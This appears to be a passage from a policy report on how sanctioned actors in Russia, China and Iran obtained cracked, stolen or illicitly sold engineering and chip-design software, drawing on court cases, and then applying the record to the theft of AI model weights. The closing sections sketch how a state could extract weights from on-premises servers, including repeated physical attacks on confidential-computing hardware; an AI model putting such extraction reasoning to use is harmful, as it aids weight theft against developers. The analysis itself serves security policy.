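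Synopsys also alleged that InnoGrit employees had downloaded counterfeit keys from an Iranian website and a program for generating such keys from a Chinese one. Employees in China and Canada allegedly used the generated keys too. In June 2019 the court ordered a preliminary injunction after finding that Synopsys was likely to win its claims that InnoGrit had bypassed the licence check. This was not a final judgment, but the allegations were supported by a forensic expert's inspection of InnoGrit's computers.

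InnoGrit had paid for some of the software. A company like this could have had a legitimate relationship with Synopsys and used unlicensed copies elsewhere. A factory would have found it much harder to recognise as a pirate than a company with only cracked copies.

A second case is stronger evidence that companies use cracked EDA software for serious work. AzurEngine, a start-up in San Diego, was designing a chip with a Chinese partner when Synopsys detected more than 15,000 uses of its software with counterfeit keys. In *Synopsys, Inc v. AzurEngine Technologies, Inc et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ordered AzurEngine to stop. AzurEngine said it had believed its partner was providing a valid licence, and argued that its engineers had reached the software through servers in China. It also told the court that an injunction could be "devastating"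 because the software was a critical tool in a major project already under way, which suggests that the cracked software was good enough to design a chip.

Synopsys' director of licence compliance estimated in the same case that piracy cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Like other vendors' estimates of lost sales, the figure may include many users who would never have paid.

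The largest of these cases by number of uses involves Yunjing, a Chinese group that sells robot vacuum cleaners under the name Narwal. Cadence sued the group after the reporting function in Cadence's software recorded more than 200,000 unauthorised uses between January 2022 and July 2025. The data included at least 80 usernames linked to Narwal email addresses. Cadence said it had written to the company since at least 2024 asking for an audit, without success. Narwal pointed to its internal rules against unlicensed software but named a third-party website as the source of any Cadence software on its computers. The company may well have wanted programs for designing circuit boards, which need no process design kit from a chip factory, and in that case the kits would not have protected Cadence.

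In March 2026 the Northern California court allowed *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (2026) to proceed. Narwal had argued that it did nothing in the United States. The judge disagreed because the licence check relied partly on a file that Cadence said it generated and maintained in California. She also found that Narwal had accepted Cadence's contract, including its choice of a Californian court, even though an automated installer had clicked "I accept". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* calls the reasoning correct but its implications "sweeping", because it would let American vendors sue foreign users with no other connection to the United States.

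A company that can sue over pirated software may still be unable to collect damages. Narwal has business to protect in the United States, where it advertises and has promoted its products at a conference in Nevada. Cadence also has business to protect in China, where one of the Narwal companies has filed two antitrust suits against Cadence's subsidiaries. A Chinese weapons laboratory could avoid detection by staying offline, since the Narwal defendants said the cracked software could run without an internet connection.

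### How Huawei designed its 2023 chip

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a chip SMIC made with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so American vendors needed a US licence to supply it with chip design (EDA) software. Piracy is only one of several explanations analysts have offered for how Huawei designed the chip despite this restriction.

Huawei may have been using software it bought lawfully. A former employee of a Belgian subsidiary of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, told DIGITIMES that it had bought an enormous number of ten-year licences in 2019, for tools that already supported 7-nanometre design. If the vendors delivered keys valid for the full ten years, they could not have cut Huawei off by refusing to renew its licences. But Richardson and Aarne write that Huawei's EDA contracts typically lasted one year, and cite another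 source for three years, so a ten-year term would be exceptional. They also mention a rumour that Huawei signed a multi-year contract just before the US tightened its controls in 2022, but this is harder to believe because Huawei was already on the Entity List.

Eric Chen, an analyst at DIGITIMES, suggested that Huawei could have reworked its earlier Kirin 9000 design. That would have saved a lot of work, but Huawei would still have needed EDA software to fit the design to SMIC's process. The software could have been Chinese. Huawei's rotating chairman said in 2023 that the company and its Chinese partners had largely replaced foreign tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above, and the Chinese vendor Empyrean claimed to support 7 nanometres. Both companies had an interest in making Chinese software look advanced, and Richardson and Aarne credited Empyrean with a complete set of tools only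 for 28 nanometres.

Most of the evidence that piracy occurred shows only that it was possible. Industry experts told DIGITIMES that Huawei "may" have used pirated software, but the article includes no evidence that it did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) is the one official record of what happened when Huawei looked for American software after 2019. It found that gaps in Cadence's systems had let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron download its software after the US put them on the Entity List. Cadence did not issue the licence keys needed to run most of these downloads, but the order does not establish that the software went unused. A company with the genuine program could have run it with a counterfeit key like those in the Synopsys cases.

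Old licences and an adapted design seem the most plausible explanation, though the evidence for the licences comes from one unnamed former employee. The chip therefore suggests that a vendor has little control over a customer that bought enough software before the rules changed and has a domestic factory to work with. It is poor evidence that licence checks fail against a state-backed company.

### The cut-off of 2025

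In late May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens' EDA business to stop supplying China, according to TechNode's *US reportedly orders top EDA firms to halt services to China* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. The order meant withdrawing updates from the whole country. The three companies had about 80% of the Chinese market.

The vendors could act quickly because customers downloaded the software from them. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) reports that by 29 May a source at a Chinese chip design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Siemens' program for checking layouts. Synopsys' software was still available that day. Programs already installed were expected to keep working, as Autodesk's did in Russia.

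The Financial Times expected the loss of updates and support to hurt companies that had their chips made in Taiwan. Xiaomi, which had just launched a phone chip made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, used American EDA software, as did Lenovo and Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin mining machines. These companies depended on TSMC's latest design kits and could not easily use outdated or cracked programs. Huawei, which US controls had targeted for years, was probably less exposed because it already had to manage without the vendors and could have its chips made in China.

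The Wire China reports that the restrictions lasted little more than a month. If Richardson and Aarne are right about how often kits change, a typical customer missed one or two updates. The restrictions showed that vendors could block downloads within days, but they were far too short to show whether Chinese designers could have kept producing advanced chips without those downloads.

The Wire China concluded that the ban had helped Chinese developers of EDA software, whose customers now had a reason to doubt their American suppliers. The American vendors were already losing market share in China. Reinsch and Junusova put the three companies' share at nearly 70%, down from about 90% six years earlier, although another passage of their CSIS report gives more than 80%. They argue that export controls speed up this decline. The report received funding from chip equipment companies and an association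 of EDA suppliers, which would benefit from looser controls. The argument is still plausible, since a customer who fears losing updates has good reason to pay for a second supplier.

### Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university

The best-documented case of a Chinese military body getting American EDA software did not involve a cracked copy. Cadence sold it the products.

The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which reports to China's Central Military Commission. In February 2015 the US put it on the Entity List because it had used American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which the US believed supported work on nuclear explosions. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer told staff that sales to the university would need a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead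 Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (2025).

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC), which had been a customer since 2002. Cadence's database listed CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on the university campus. In May 2015 the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive".

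Many Cadence employees had reason to know who the customer was. Sales staff had invited CSCC's people to training courses abroad in letters addressed to the university's School of Computer. Technicians installed equipment on the campus, and one explained that the site had no email or internet because it was "military related with very strict rules". An offline network like this would have kept Cadence's software from sending back data about its users, but Cadence did not need that data to identify the customer because its own staff had been inside the building.

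Managers outside China had warnings too. In 2016 the vice president for Asia Pacific told a senior colleague that CSCC made chips for TianHe, and complained that Cadence was losing business by stopping shipments over a late payment. In 2020 a credit manager noted that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. After that discussion, Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC. The Justice Department also found that some employees in China had hidden the university's role from Cadence's export compliance staff. Sales commissions gave them an incentive to keep the account.

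Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in September 2020, after a change in export rules led them to check customers more closely, and they stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip design company that shared staff with both CSCC and the university. It transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021. One employee described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer". Cadence ended the arrangement in March 2021, a few days before the US also put Phytium on the Entity List.

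The Bureau of Industry and Security counted 56 illegal sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. It accepted criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of $95.3 million. Because each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, the total came to just over $140 million, about three times the value of the sales and loans.

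### Why an illicit sale is different from piracy

The failure in the Cadence case was in deciding who should get a licence key, and it happened among people who earned money when they approved a customer. Calling the case piracy would wrongly blame the licence check, which had nothing to detect because the customer received a genuine key through a genuine sale.

The university also got things that a cracked copy could not have provided. Software sales made up only $2.6 million of the total. Sales and loans of hardware used to test chip designs before manufacture, including some related software, came to about $32 million. Another $10.8 million was for ready-made designs for parts of chips. Cadence's staff also provided support on site, and in its sales plan the company promised strong backing for a 7-nanometre project.

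The US government can punish an illicit sale more easily than piracy. Cadence is based in California, where investigators could demand its emails and a court could fine it. The university faced no comparable penalty. Cadence's punishment came ten years after the US restricted the university and almost five years after the last sale to CSCC, too late to keep the software from this customer, but it gives other vendors a strong reason to check their customers.

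Chinese organisations with military connections also obtained EDA software from sources other than Cadence. In 2021 Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, traced such purchases using procurement records and other public documents. Two subsidiaries of the state electronics group CETC bought American tools through intermediaries in Hong Kong. Six months after the US put a state-owned developer of rocket motors on a list of military end users, the developer bought circuit-board software from a company that an American vendor had listed as an official distributor.

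A night vision equipment subsidiary of NORINCO, a Chinese state-owned weapons maker, bought chip design software from a reseller in Singapore. Another NORINCO subsidiary, also known by the military cover name Factory 803, bought American simulation software from a shell company in the British Virgin Islands.

Some of these purchases may have been legal, because US rules depended on the product, the buyer and the date, and not every buyer was on a restricted list. An institute linked to Beihang University, which does military research, was not listed when it bought its tools, though its procurement document noted that the US might list it later. Kharon could not establish how the shell companies had obtained the software. They may have resold genuine licences or supplied copies without the vendor's permission. The records are still good evidence that military buyers could often find a seller,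 as Russian arms makers did with PLM software.

These examples also support Richardson and Aarne's view that intermediaries matter more than hacking, but less firmly than the number of examples suggests. Purchases are easier to discover because they leave contracts, invoices and emails for researchers and prosecutors to find, whereas a military laboratory that uses a cracked copy on an offline network may leave no public trace.

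### What is known about Russia

Russian chip designers clearly depended on Western EDA software when the vendors left. Dozhdev and colleagues write that Russia used advanced foreign software for every type of chip design, and that technical support and updates ended in 2022. They say official access to the tools is restricted but demand for all of them continues. Several of them work for the industry ministry, which was asking for money to replace the tools, but they had little reason to invent a dependence that embarrasses the state.

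The best evidence that use continued comes from Bobkov and Evlampiev, who work at institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences and a state research centre. In October 2023, more than a year and a half after the invasion, they wrote that Russian design centres used foreign software for practically all their complex chip projects. They listed the Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens programs for each stage of designing chips between 28 and 65 nanometres. They worried that Western software might secretly add functions to a Russian chip, so they proposed checking the result with a trusted Russian program and, if possible, with both Cadence's and Synopsys' tools as well.

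The paper does not mention licences. It lists programs suitable for a task, which may differ from those a design centre has installed, and some centres may have been using licences they had paid for. The three-year contracts that Richardson and Aarne mention, if signed in early 2022, would have lasted until early 2025. The record on Mikron is also inconclusive, because it documents downloads that broke US export rules before the full-scale invasion, and Cadence withheld the keys for most of the software that Mikron, Huawei and SMIC downloaded.

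Unlicensed use in Russian chip design is an inference, though a fairly strong one by now. EDA vendors had mostly stopped selling perpetual licences by about 2015, and ordinary contracts from before the withdrawal should have expired. A Russian design centre that still uses Western tools in late 2026 probably has an old perpetual licence, an unusually long contract, a licence obtained through an intermediary, or a cracked copy. The first two are licensed use, but using a cracked copy is unlicensed, and so is using an intermediary's licence if the vendor never permitted its use in Russia. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how common each one is. Nanosoft's 70% figure for engineering software in general can't be applied to chip design, because chip designers depend on their vendors and factories in a different way.

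The state's purchasing plans are further evidence that Russia has no full replacement. The ministry aims to finish the first stage of its programme, software for digital chips down to 90 nanometres, by the end of 2026. Its chart assigns many basic steps, including the checks on a chip's timing and layout, to state contracts dated 2026. CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026) reported in September that the ministry planned to launch a tender for 28-nanometre software before the end of the year. The ministry's roadmap sets a 2029 deadline for that stage.

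Russia plans to spend 54.6 billion roubles (about $670 million) on developing its own chip design software by 2030, according to iXBT.com's *В России разработают отечественную САПР для проектирования 28-нанометровых чипов* (2026). The government would probably not budget this much if it thought cracked or expired copies were good enough for the long term. It may worry about missing updates, hidden functions or the difficulty of setting up a new 28-nanometre factory in Zelenograd without the vendors' help. The tenders do not show how much unlicensed software is in use in the meantime.

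Russia makes chips only down to 90 nanometres, well within the range where Richardson and Aarne think even an individual can manage with pirated software. A Russian factory has no obvious reason to turn away a customer who uses it. Design centres that have their chips made in Russia may therefore be able to keep using their old Western programs for years, and the ministry may find it as hard to get them to switch as Nanosoft has with AutoCAD users.

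## Cracked and stolen engineering software in China and Iran

Cracked engineering software was for sale online long before the sanctions on Russia. From April 2008 to June 2011, Xiang Li, who lived in the Chinese city of Chengdu, sold it to more than 400 customers in over 60 countries, mainly through a website called Crack99. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2013) describes this trade in unusual detail because investigators had Li's emails and undercover agents had been buying from him for well over a year.

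### The Crack99 catalogue

The site advertised more than 2,000 products. A sample of 144 sales includes 25 copies of Siemens NX, 24 of SolidWorks, 20 of CATIA and 15 of Mastercam, all standard tools for designing or machining parts. Li charged the agents $200 for HyperSizer, a program worth about $50,000 that analyses stress in aircraft structures. Satellite Tool Kit, which simulates missile launches and flight paths, cost them $1,000 instead of more than $150,000.

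Prosecutors valued the software Li distributed at over $100 million, which probably overstates the vendors' losses for the same reason as BSA's early estimates. CATIA makes up $76 million of the $97 million in the sample, because prosecutors counted each copy at $3.8 million. They could confirm only about $60,000 in proceeds, though they had no records from payment companies outside the United States. Prosecutors compared Li to a thief who steals the Hope Diamond and sells it for $25, but Dassault could still sell CATIA after it was copied.

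According to the prosecutors, loose groups of crackers, mostly in China and Russia, disabled the programs' licence checks and posted the cracked copies on forums, where middlemen like Li collected them. Li helped his customers install and run the programs, and exchanged more than 25,000 emails with them. Prosecutors argued that complex cracked software was often useless without such a middleman. They had reason to stress his role because they wanted a long sentence, but the number of emails suggests that many buyers did need help.

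Li told one customer that a cracked copy came with no updates, but the customer could buy a cracked copy of the next version. Li had version 9.2.1 of Satellite Tool Kit within weeks of its release and charged the agents $2,000 for it. Withholding updates therefore does little to stop people from using pirated copies of a popular program, as long as crackers keep up with new versions.

One of Li's sales shows how little an export ban can do once a cracked copy is on the market. In February 2010 a Syrian asked an American company for a quote on chip design software worth about $24,000. The company replied that US law forbade the sale, and he then bought a cracked copy from Li for $185.

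### Cracked software in American defence work

The prosecutors wrote that Li's customers included foreign governments but did not name any, and the military use documented in the case was American. The case is therefore good evidence that pirated software was being sold, but it provides little evidence about Chinese or Iranian arms makers.

Wronald Best was chief scientist at a Kentucky company that made components for military equipment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chief Scientist Of Government Contractor Sentenced To One Year In Prison* (2013) reports that he paid just over $6,000 for more than 60 cracked programs worth $2.3 million. He used them to design parts for Patriot missiles and for the Black Hawk and presidential helicopters. He also used his position to get trial licences from vendors, and passed the software on to crackers. The vendors' checks on him were appropriate, but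 he did work for an American defence contractor, so he passed them.

Cosburn Wedderburn, an engineer at NASA, paid $1,800 for 12 programs, according to the NZ Herald. Prosecutors valued them at over $1.2 million. He put them on a NASA network and used them on a private contract to run heat simulations for Huawei. His lawyer said he had just wanted to do his job better.

A judge sentenced Best to a year in prison. Wedderburn received probation because he had helped the investigators, the Associated Press reported in *Ex-NASA Engineer Gets Probation In Software Piracy*. Li got 12 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy* (2013). Prosecutors had asked for 17 and a half years.

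Li had ignored and deleted the vendors' demands to stop, and the agents could arrest him only because he left China. In June 2011 they posed as American resellers, got him to fly to Saipan, an American island in the Pacific, and arrested him at a hotel. His co-defendant, Chun Yan Li, stayed in China and was still free in 2013, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former scientist sentenced in software piracy case*.

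Prosecutors called Li a manager in an international crime organisation, partly because of his own boasts to customers. Li told a probation officer that people put such software online for free and that perhaps ten million people in China were doing something illegal with software, though he had an obvious reason to make the trade sound normal. Either way, Li was easy to replace, since Best alone had dealt with about 35 crackers.

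### MATLAB at Chinese universities

Cracked copies were easy to find in China, but this does not show that military institutes relied on them. Many of these institutes could get genuine software, or at least pay someone who claimed to supply it.

The best-known cut-off concerned MATLAB, a mathematical computing program that engineers use to model and simulate systems. On 5 June 2020 the US put two universities in the northeastern city of Harbin on the Entity List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), they were listed because both had acquired or tried to acquire American products for military programmes, and one, the Harbin Institute of Technology, had sought US technology for missiles.

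MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, acted within days. *Chinese FM responds to MATLAB's ban on two Chinese universities* (2020), a report from the Chinese state media outlet CGTN, quotes an email from the company telling users it could no longer give them technical or customer support. Lew and Xue report in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that students also lost access to the program. The students said they had alternatives, including open-source programs. It is only a guess, but some may have turned to cracked copies, since MATLAB was among the programs Li had brought to Saipan nine years earlier.

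Beihang University in Beijing had been on the same list since 2001 and was still teaching a course in MATLAB in 2020. Lew's *Another Chinese school dodges US software export controls* cites tender documents showing that the university had bought the program through third parties in China. An American trade lawyer thought the US had probably not licensed the purchase, though she could not rule it out. If she was right, Beihang broke export rules without needing a cracked copy, and Harbin could have tried the same.

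### A licence key for Beihang

In one such case, Jonathan Soong, an American software administrator, sold flight-control software that the US Army had developed. His employer, the Universities Space Research Association, distributed the software under a contract with NASA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2022), the criminal charging document, describes the sale of CIFER, a program that builds a model of an aircraft from flight-test data.

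A Beihang representative asked for CIFER in April 2017. Soong, whose duties included screening customers, replied that the university had raised red flags and asked whether the representative belonged to another organisation that could buy the software. They settled on a small Beijing company as the buyer on paper, and the company paid $2,182 in January 2018.

The representative asked Soong to issue the key for a particular computer, but Soong sent a key for a different program by mistake. In July the representative wrote that the university still lacked the right key, and Soong sent it. Because of the licence check, Beihang apparently went more than six months without a working copy, and then asked the supplier for help. Perhaps nobody had cracked such a specialised program, or perhaps $2,182 was too little to make cracking it worthwhile.

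Soong's employer found out when NASA asked about sales to Chinese buyers. Soong first fabricated evidence that he had checked the customers, then confessed. He received 20 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Company That Self-Disclosed Export Control Offenses*. He had also embezzled tens of thousands of dollars from software sales. As in Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university, the weak point was a person authorized to issue keys.

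### Software for hypersonic missiles

In October 2022 The Washington Post published an investigation of American technology in Chinese research on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Its reporters used procurement documents to trace over 300 sales since 2019 to groups that worked on hypersonic missiles or on missiles generally. At least 50 of the buyers were on the Entity List. The total includes laboratory equipment as well as software.

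Simulation software mattered to these groups because wind tunnel tests and launches are expensive. A scientist at a university laboratory that tests hypersonic vehicles told the newspaper that some of the work was impossible without foreign technology. Six scientists in military laboratories and universities described almost unrestricted access to it.

In one case, the newspaper traced a genuine program most of the way from its vendor. Zona Technology, an Arizona company, makes software that predicts how air loads bend an aircraft or missile in flight. In 2019 its distributor for China, Jon Ding, licensed the software to Hifar, a Beijing company whose website lists more than 50 military groups and suppliers as partners. Hifar presented the software at a hypersonics conference, and the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics bought it a month later. Two military scientists said the academy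 had been instrumental in designing the vehicle China tested in 2021, though it is unknown whether anyone used Zona's program in that work.

Ding said he had warned Hifar not to sell to restricted groups but had not checked, because "they promised me and I trust them". Nothing in this account suggests piracy, and the academy was not on the Entity List. The sale could still have broken a separate US rule against knowingly supplying missile development.

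The evidence about Ansys is less clear. Procurement documents show that the Beijing Institute of Technology bought Ansys software in 2020 from a subsidiary of Ansys' Chinese partner, shortly after the US put the institute on the Entity List. The newspaper found seven more sales to restricted or missile-related groups, some of them through companies with no apparent link to that partner. Ansys said it had no record of sales to three of the institutions the newspaper named, and suggested that they might have obtained pirated copies.

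Both explanations could be true. A tender document shows that an institute paid a reseller, but not whether the reseller supplied a genuine licence or a cracked copy. The same uncertainty applies to NORINCO's purchase from a shell company. If the reseller ordered a genuine licence in another customer's name, Ansys would have recorded the sale under that name. Ansys had a reason to prefer the piracy explanation, which made it the victim.

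One of the three institutions was the National University of Defense Technology, which also bought from Cadence under an alias. Its researchers published a paper on controlling hypersonic missiles that openly names Ansys as the source of most of their simulations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US software fuels China's military research, despite Washington ban*. The article does not report how they got the software.

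The Beijing Institute of Technology got Siemens software through a Siemens partner, which won the contract a few days after the US listed the institute. The bidding must have begun earlier, when the sale may still have been lawful. Siemens told The Washington Post that it routinely stops selling to restricted organisations but declined to discuss specific customers. According to Kharon's *Chinese Aerospace Institute Added to U.S. Export Control List*, an affiliate of Beihang bought American circuit-board software from the developer's Chinese partner between 2021 and 2023, and the US did not list the affiliate until March 2023.

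Another scientist told The Washington Post that military institutes and suppliers often share foreign technology freely with one another, because a colleague who needs a program for a project can ask for it. If an institute that is still allowed to buy American software shares it with one that is not, the second institute has unlicensed software without cracking it or buying it through a reseller, so it has no purchase record. It is unclear how the institutes share programs that are tied to one computer or server. They may lend the computer, share access to the server, or run the simulation for each other.

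Chinese military research institutes' purchases of engineering software through intermediaries are well documented, at least up to 2023, while piracy is mostly a possibility that Ansys raised. This may partly be because procurement databases record purchases, not piracy. But an institute that pays a reseller when it could get a cracked program for a few hundred dollars must think it is getting something more, perhaps updates, training or a program nobody has cracked.

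### What Iranian buyers and foreign vendors can do

Since 1995, US rules have banned the supply of goods, technology and services to Iran without a Treasury licence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2016) in the Arrow Tech case. The ban also covers sales through a third country if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the product is meant for Iran. A reseller in Beijing can buy Ansys software for a carmaker and divert it to a missile institute, whereas a reseller in Tehran has no lawful customer to use as cover. These rules apply to American suppliers and products, so they do not by themselves determine what Siemens or Dassault could sell.

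Iranian law offers little help to foreign vendors. Iran's software law of 2000 protects programs first produced and distributed in Iran, and the country has long stayed outside the Berne Convention, under which most countries protect each other's copyrights. An Iranian court would therefore probably not protect a program first released in the United States. Using such a program without a licence may not be an offence in Iran, whereas it is still one in Russia, even if nobody prosecutes it.

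### The theft of PRODAS

Arrow Tech, a small company in Vermont, makes PRODAS, a program for designing projectiles "from bullets to GPS guided artillery shells". It sold for $40,000 to $800,000, depending on the options and support. Customers downloaded a locked copy and received a dongle that unlocked it. The US classes PRODAS as a defence article, so every foreign customer needed approval from the State Department.

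In April 2016 a grand jury in Vermont charged two Iranians, Mohammed Saeed Ajily and Mohammed Reza Rezakhah, with stealing engineering software. Prosecutors allege that Ajily, a businessman, took orders from Iranian customers, told a group of hackers which programs to obtain or crack, and sold the software through several companies. Government and military bodies allegedly paid him and sent him certificates of appreciation.

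Rezakhah did the technical work. He and a third man, Nima Golestaneh, also ran a business called Dongle Labs, which sold ways around the protection on many kinds of software. Golestaneh obtained servers in Canada and the Netherlands to make the intrusions harder to trace.

According to the indictment, Ajily assigned Rezakhah to crack software for an Iranian customer as early as August 2007. In January 2012, Ajily advertised a version of PRODAS and said he could supply it without American permission. On 22 October 2012, Rezakhah broke into at least one of Arrow Tech's computers and copied PRODAS and other company data to the Dutch server. The stolen version dated only from about June. Ajily offered PRODAS again in April 2013.

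Ajily was advertising the program nine months before the break-in, so he may already have had an older version, or he may have been advertising something he hoped to get. If he had an older version, the theft got him an update, and a customer under a total embargo would have had a version only a few months old.

Prosecutors allege that Rezakhah was in the business of bypassing dongles and similar protections, but the indictment does not state how PRODAS was unlocked or whether anyone in Iran ran it.

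The indictment also names institutions that Ajily mentioned in the January 2012 advertisement, where he claimed that his group could get software for Iranian organisations despite the sanctions. They included Malek Ashtar Defense University, Shiraz Electro Optic Industry and three civilian universities in Tehran (Tehran University, Sharif and Khajeh Nasir). The advertisement does not prove that any of them used PRODAS, since a seller has good reason to name prestigious organisations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company* alleges more generally that Ajily sold software to universities and to military and government bodies, and states that the charges are only accusations.

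A defendant has admitted only part of this account. Golestaneh pleaded guilty to wire fraud and unauthorised computer access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Computer Hacking of Vermont Company*. Turkey had arrested him in 2013 and extradited him to the United States, the Wisconsin Project's *Who are the Iranian Sanctions Violators Pardoned on Implementation Day?* reports. Obama gave him a full pardon in January 2016 (*Executive Grant of Clemency*), three months before the grand jury charged the other two. The court issued arrest warrants for both.

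One indictment and a salesman's client list suggest that some state-linked users in Iran wanted cracked American tools and that a business existed to supply them. This is too little evidence to judge Iranian universities and industry as a whole, or to tell how many engineers used such tools, or which ones. The lawsuit in which Synopsys accused InnoGrit of downloading counterfeit keys from an Iranian website adds a little evidence that Iranian crackers also served people abroad.

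### Russia, China and Iran compared

The kind of unlicensed use a state-linked engineer is likely to need depends partly on the country's access to Western vendors. These vendors served Russia openly until 2022, so a Russian arms maker can run old perpetual licences for years. Most Chinese companies can still buy from them, so a Chinese missile institute can order through a company that is allowed to buy. Iran has been closed to American vendors since 1995, so for most American programs an Iranian institute would have to find a foreign intermediary willing to risk prosecution, or use a cracked or stolen copy.

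Cracked copies are therefore likely to matter most in Iran and least in China's military institutes. Russia would probably fall in between and become more like Iran as its old licences and computers wear out. The evidence fits this order but does not test it, because the sources measure different things. The Russian figures come mainly from a competing vendor, the Chinese evidence from tender documents and the Iranian evidence from a prosecution.

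Access to updates also varies more than the length of each embargo would suggest. Many Russian plants still use the versions they had in 2022, whereas the Iranian group allegedly stole a version that was four months old. Rezakhah would have had to break in again to get the next update, however. Chinese institutes that buy through resellers can get new versions most easily, but they can lose access suddenly, as the Harbin students did.

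In all these cases, American prosecutors had some success against suppliers, but only those they could physically reach. Soong lived in the United States, Li flew to Saipan and Golestaneh was in Turkey.

Russia also already had people with the skills to get around the cut-off when it came. A decade before Autodesk left the country, prosecutors in the Crack99 case had said that many of the crackers were in Russia. A Russian design office that lost its licence in 2024 did not have to wait for a trade in cracked copies to develop, as an Iranian one might have had to in 1995.

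## What the record implies for the theft of AI model weights

A state-linked user could obtain a closed AI model in two ways. A ministry might lawfully buy a protected copy to run on its own machines, then fall out with the vendor and refuse to stop using it. An intelligence service might steal the weights, or get someone to divert them, without ever having a contract.

The ministry would be in much the same position as the Russian defence plants that, according to a Siemens reseller, still run PLM systems on old perpetual licences. Siemens gave up control of the software when it delivered the licence key. For the intelligence service, the closest precedents are the theft of PRODAS from Arrow Tech and Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university under an alias. In those cases the user should never have had the program, and the vendor's best chance of preventing that was to secure its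 own computers or check its customers.

### Closed models on customers' machines

An AI company can avoid the problem of the stubborn ministry by keeping the weights to itself. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI giving this reason for offering outsiders its most capable models only through an API, an online interface that receives questions and returns answers.

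Many banks, hospitals and governments want to run AI models where they keep their data. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, would run on customers' premises, with or without an internet connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the release that August included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises the product with a single licence per server, much as a CAD vendor might.

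The smallest version entered preview in April 2026. Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, offers a Dell server with eight Nvidia AI chips that runs Gemini with no connection to Google, and the customer may own the server. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the server contains the full model, which stays only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects the server to Google over a private line or swaps it. Driggers was announcing a product, so he had little reason to discuss its weaknesses.

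Google also plans to put Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local partners run for customers who worry about foreign interference. As of November 2026, it had not set a launch date. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the partner can run the system for up to 12 months without any connection to Google and can block updates in extreme cases. An ordinary Autodesk subscription allows 30 days offline. A partner that turned hostile could use the 12 months to keep running the system against Google's wishes.

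### Why the precedent might carry over

A state that holds a copy of a model has most of the advantages that Russian arms makers have with CAD software. It owns the machine, can disconnect it from the internet and can ignore a foreign court. It can also fail many times, because it has to extract the weights only once. The weights are then an ordinary file that it can copy to other machines with almost no effort.

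Weights are also easier to keep using than chip design software. A designer with a cracked Synopsys program still needs current design kits from the chip factory, and a factory like TSMC can refuse to supply them. A copied model, like an old CAD program, works without new files from its developer. Its training data won't cover recent events, but the holder can include new documents in the prompt.

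These points apply fully to a thief who has the weights in readable form. They apply less well to the ministry, because it may be able to use the copy on its server but not read it.

### How encrypted weights differ from a licensed program

Crackers can defeat a licence check because the owner of an ordinary computer can change whatever it runs. Confidential computing is meant to remove this ability. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) explains that it uses the hardware to protect data cryptographically even while a program is working with it.

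For a model, this typically works as follows:

1. The vendor delivers the weights as an encrypted file.
2. When the server starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs a report with a key built into the chip.
3. A key service compares the report with a list of approved software. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside a protected area. The customer can send questions and receive answers but can't read the area's contents.

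Dell says the model and the data on its servers stay encrypted from system memory to the memory of the AI chips. If the customer alters the approved software, the report on that software changes and the decryption key does not arrive. Bypassing the check, which is enough to crack a CAD program, would leave the customer with an unreadable file.

This protects the weights better than a licence check does, but the decryption key still has to be somewhere in the machine while the model runs. Researchers have published physical attacks that recover secrets from such processors when the attacker has the machine. A state laboratory could repeat those attacks with more money and no deadline.

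An attacker would still have a harder job than a software cracker, who can copy a program many times and ruin most of the copies in private. If Driggers is right about the tamper response, one failed attempt on a Cirrascale server erases the model and leaves a machine that the customer must send back. A bank would have trouble explaining the damage. A state could buy several servers through different companies and keep the ones it damaged, though the missing servers would alert Google.

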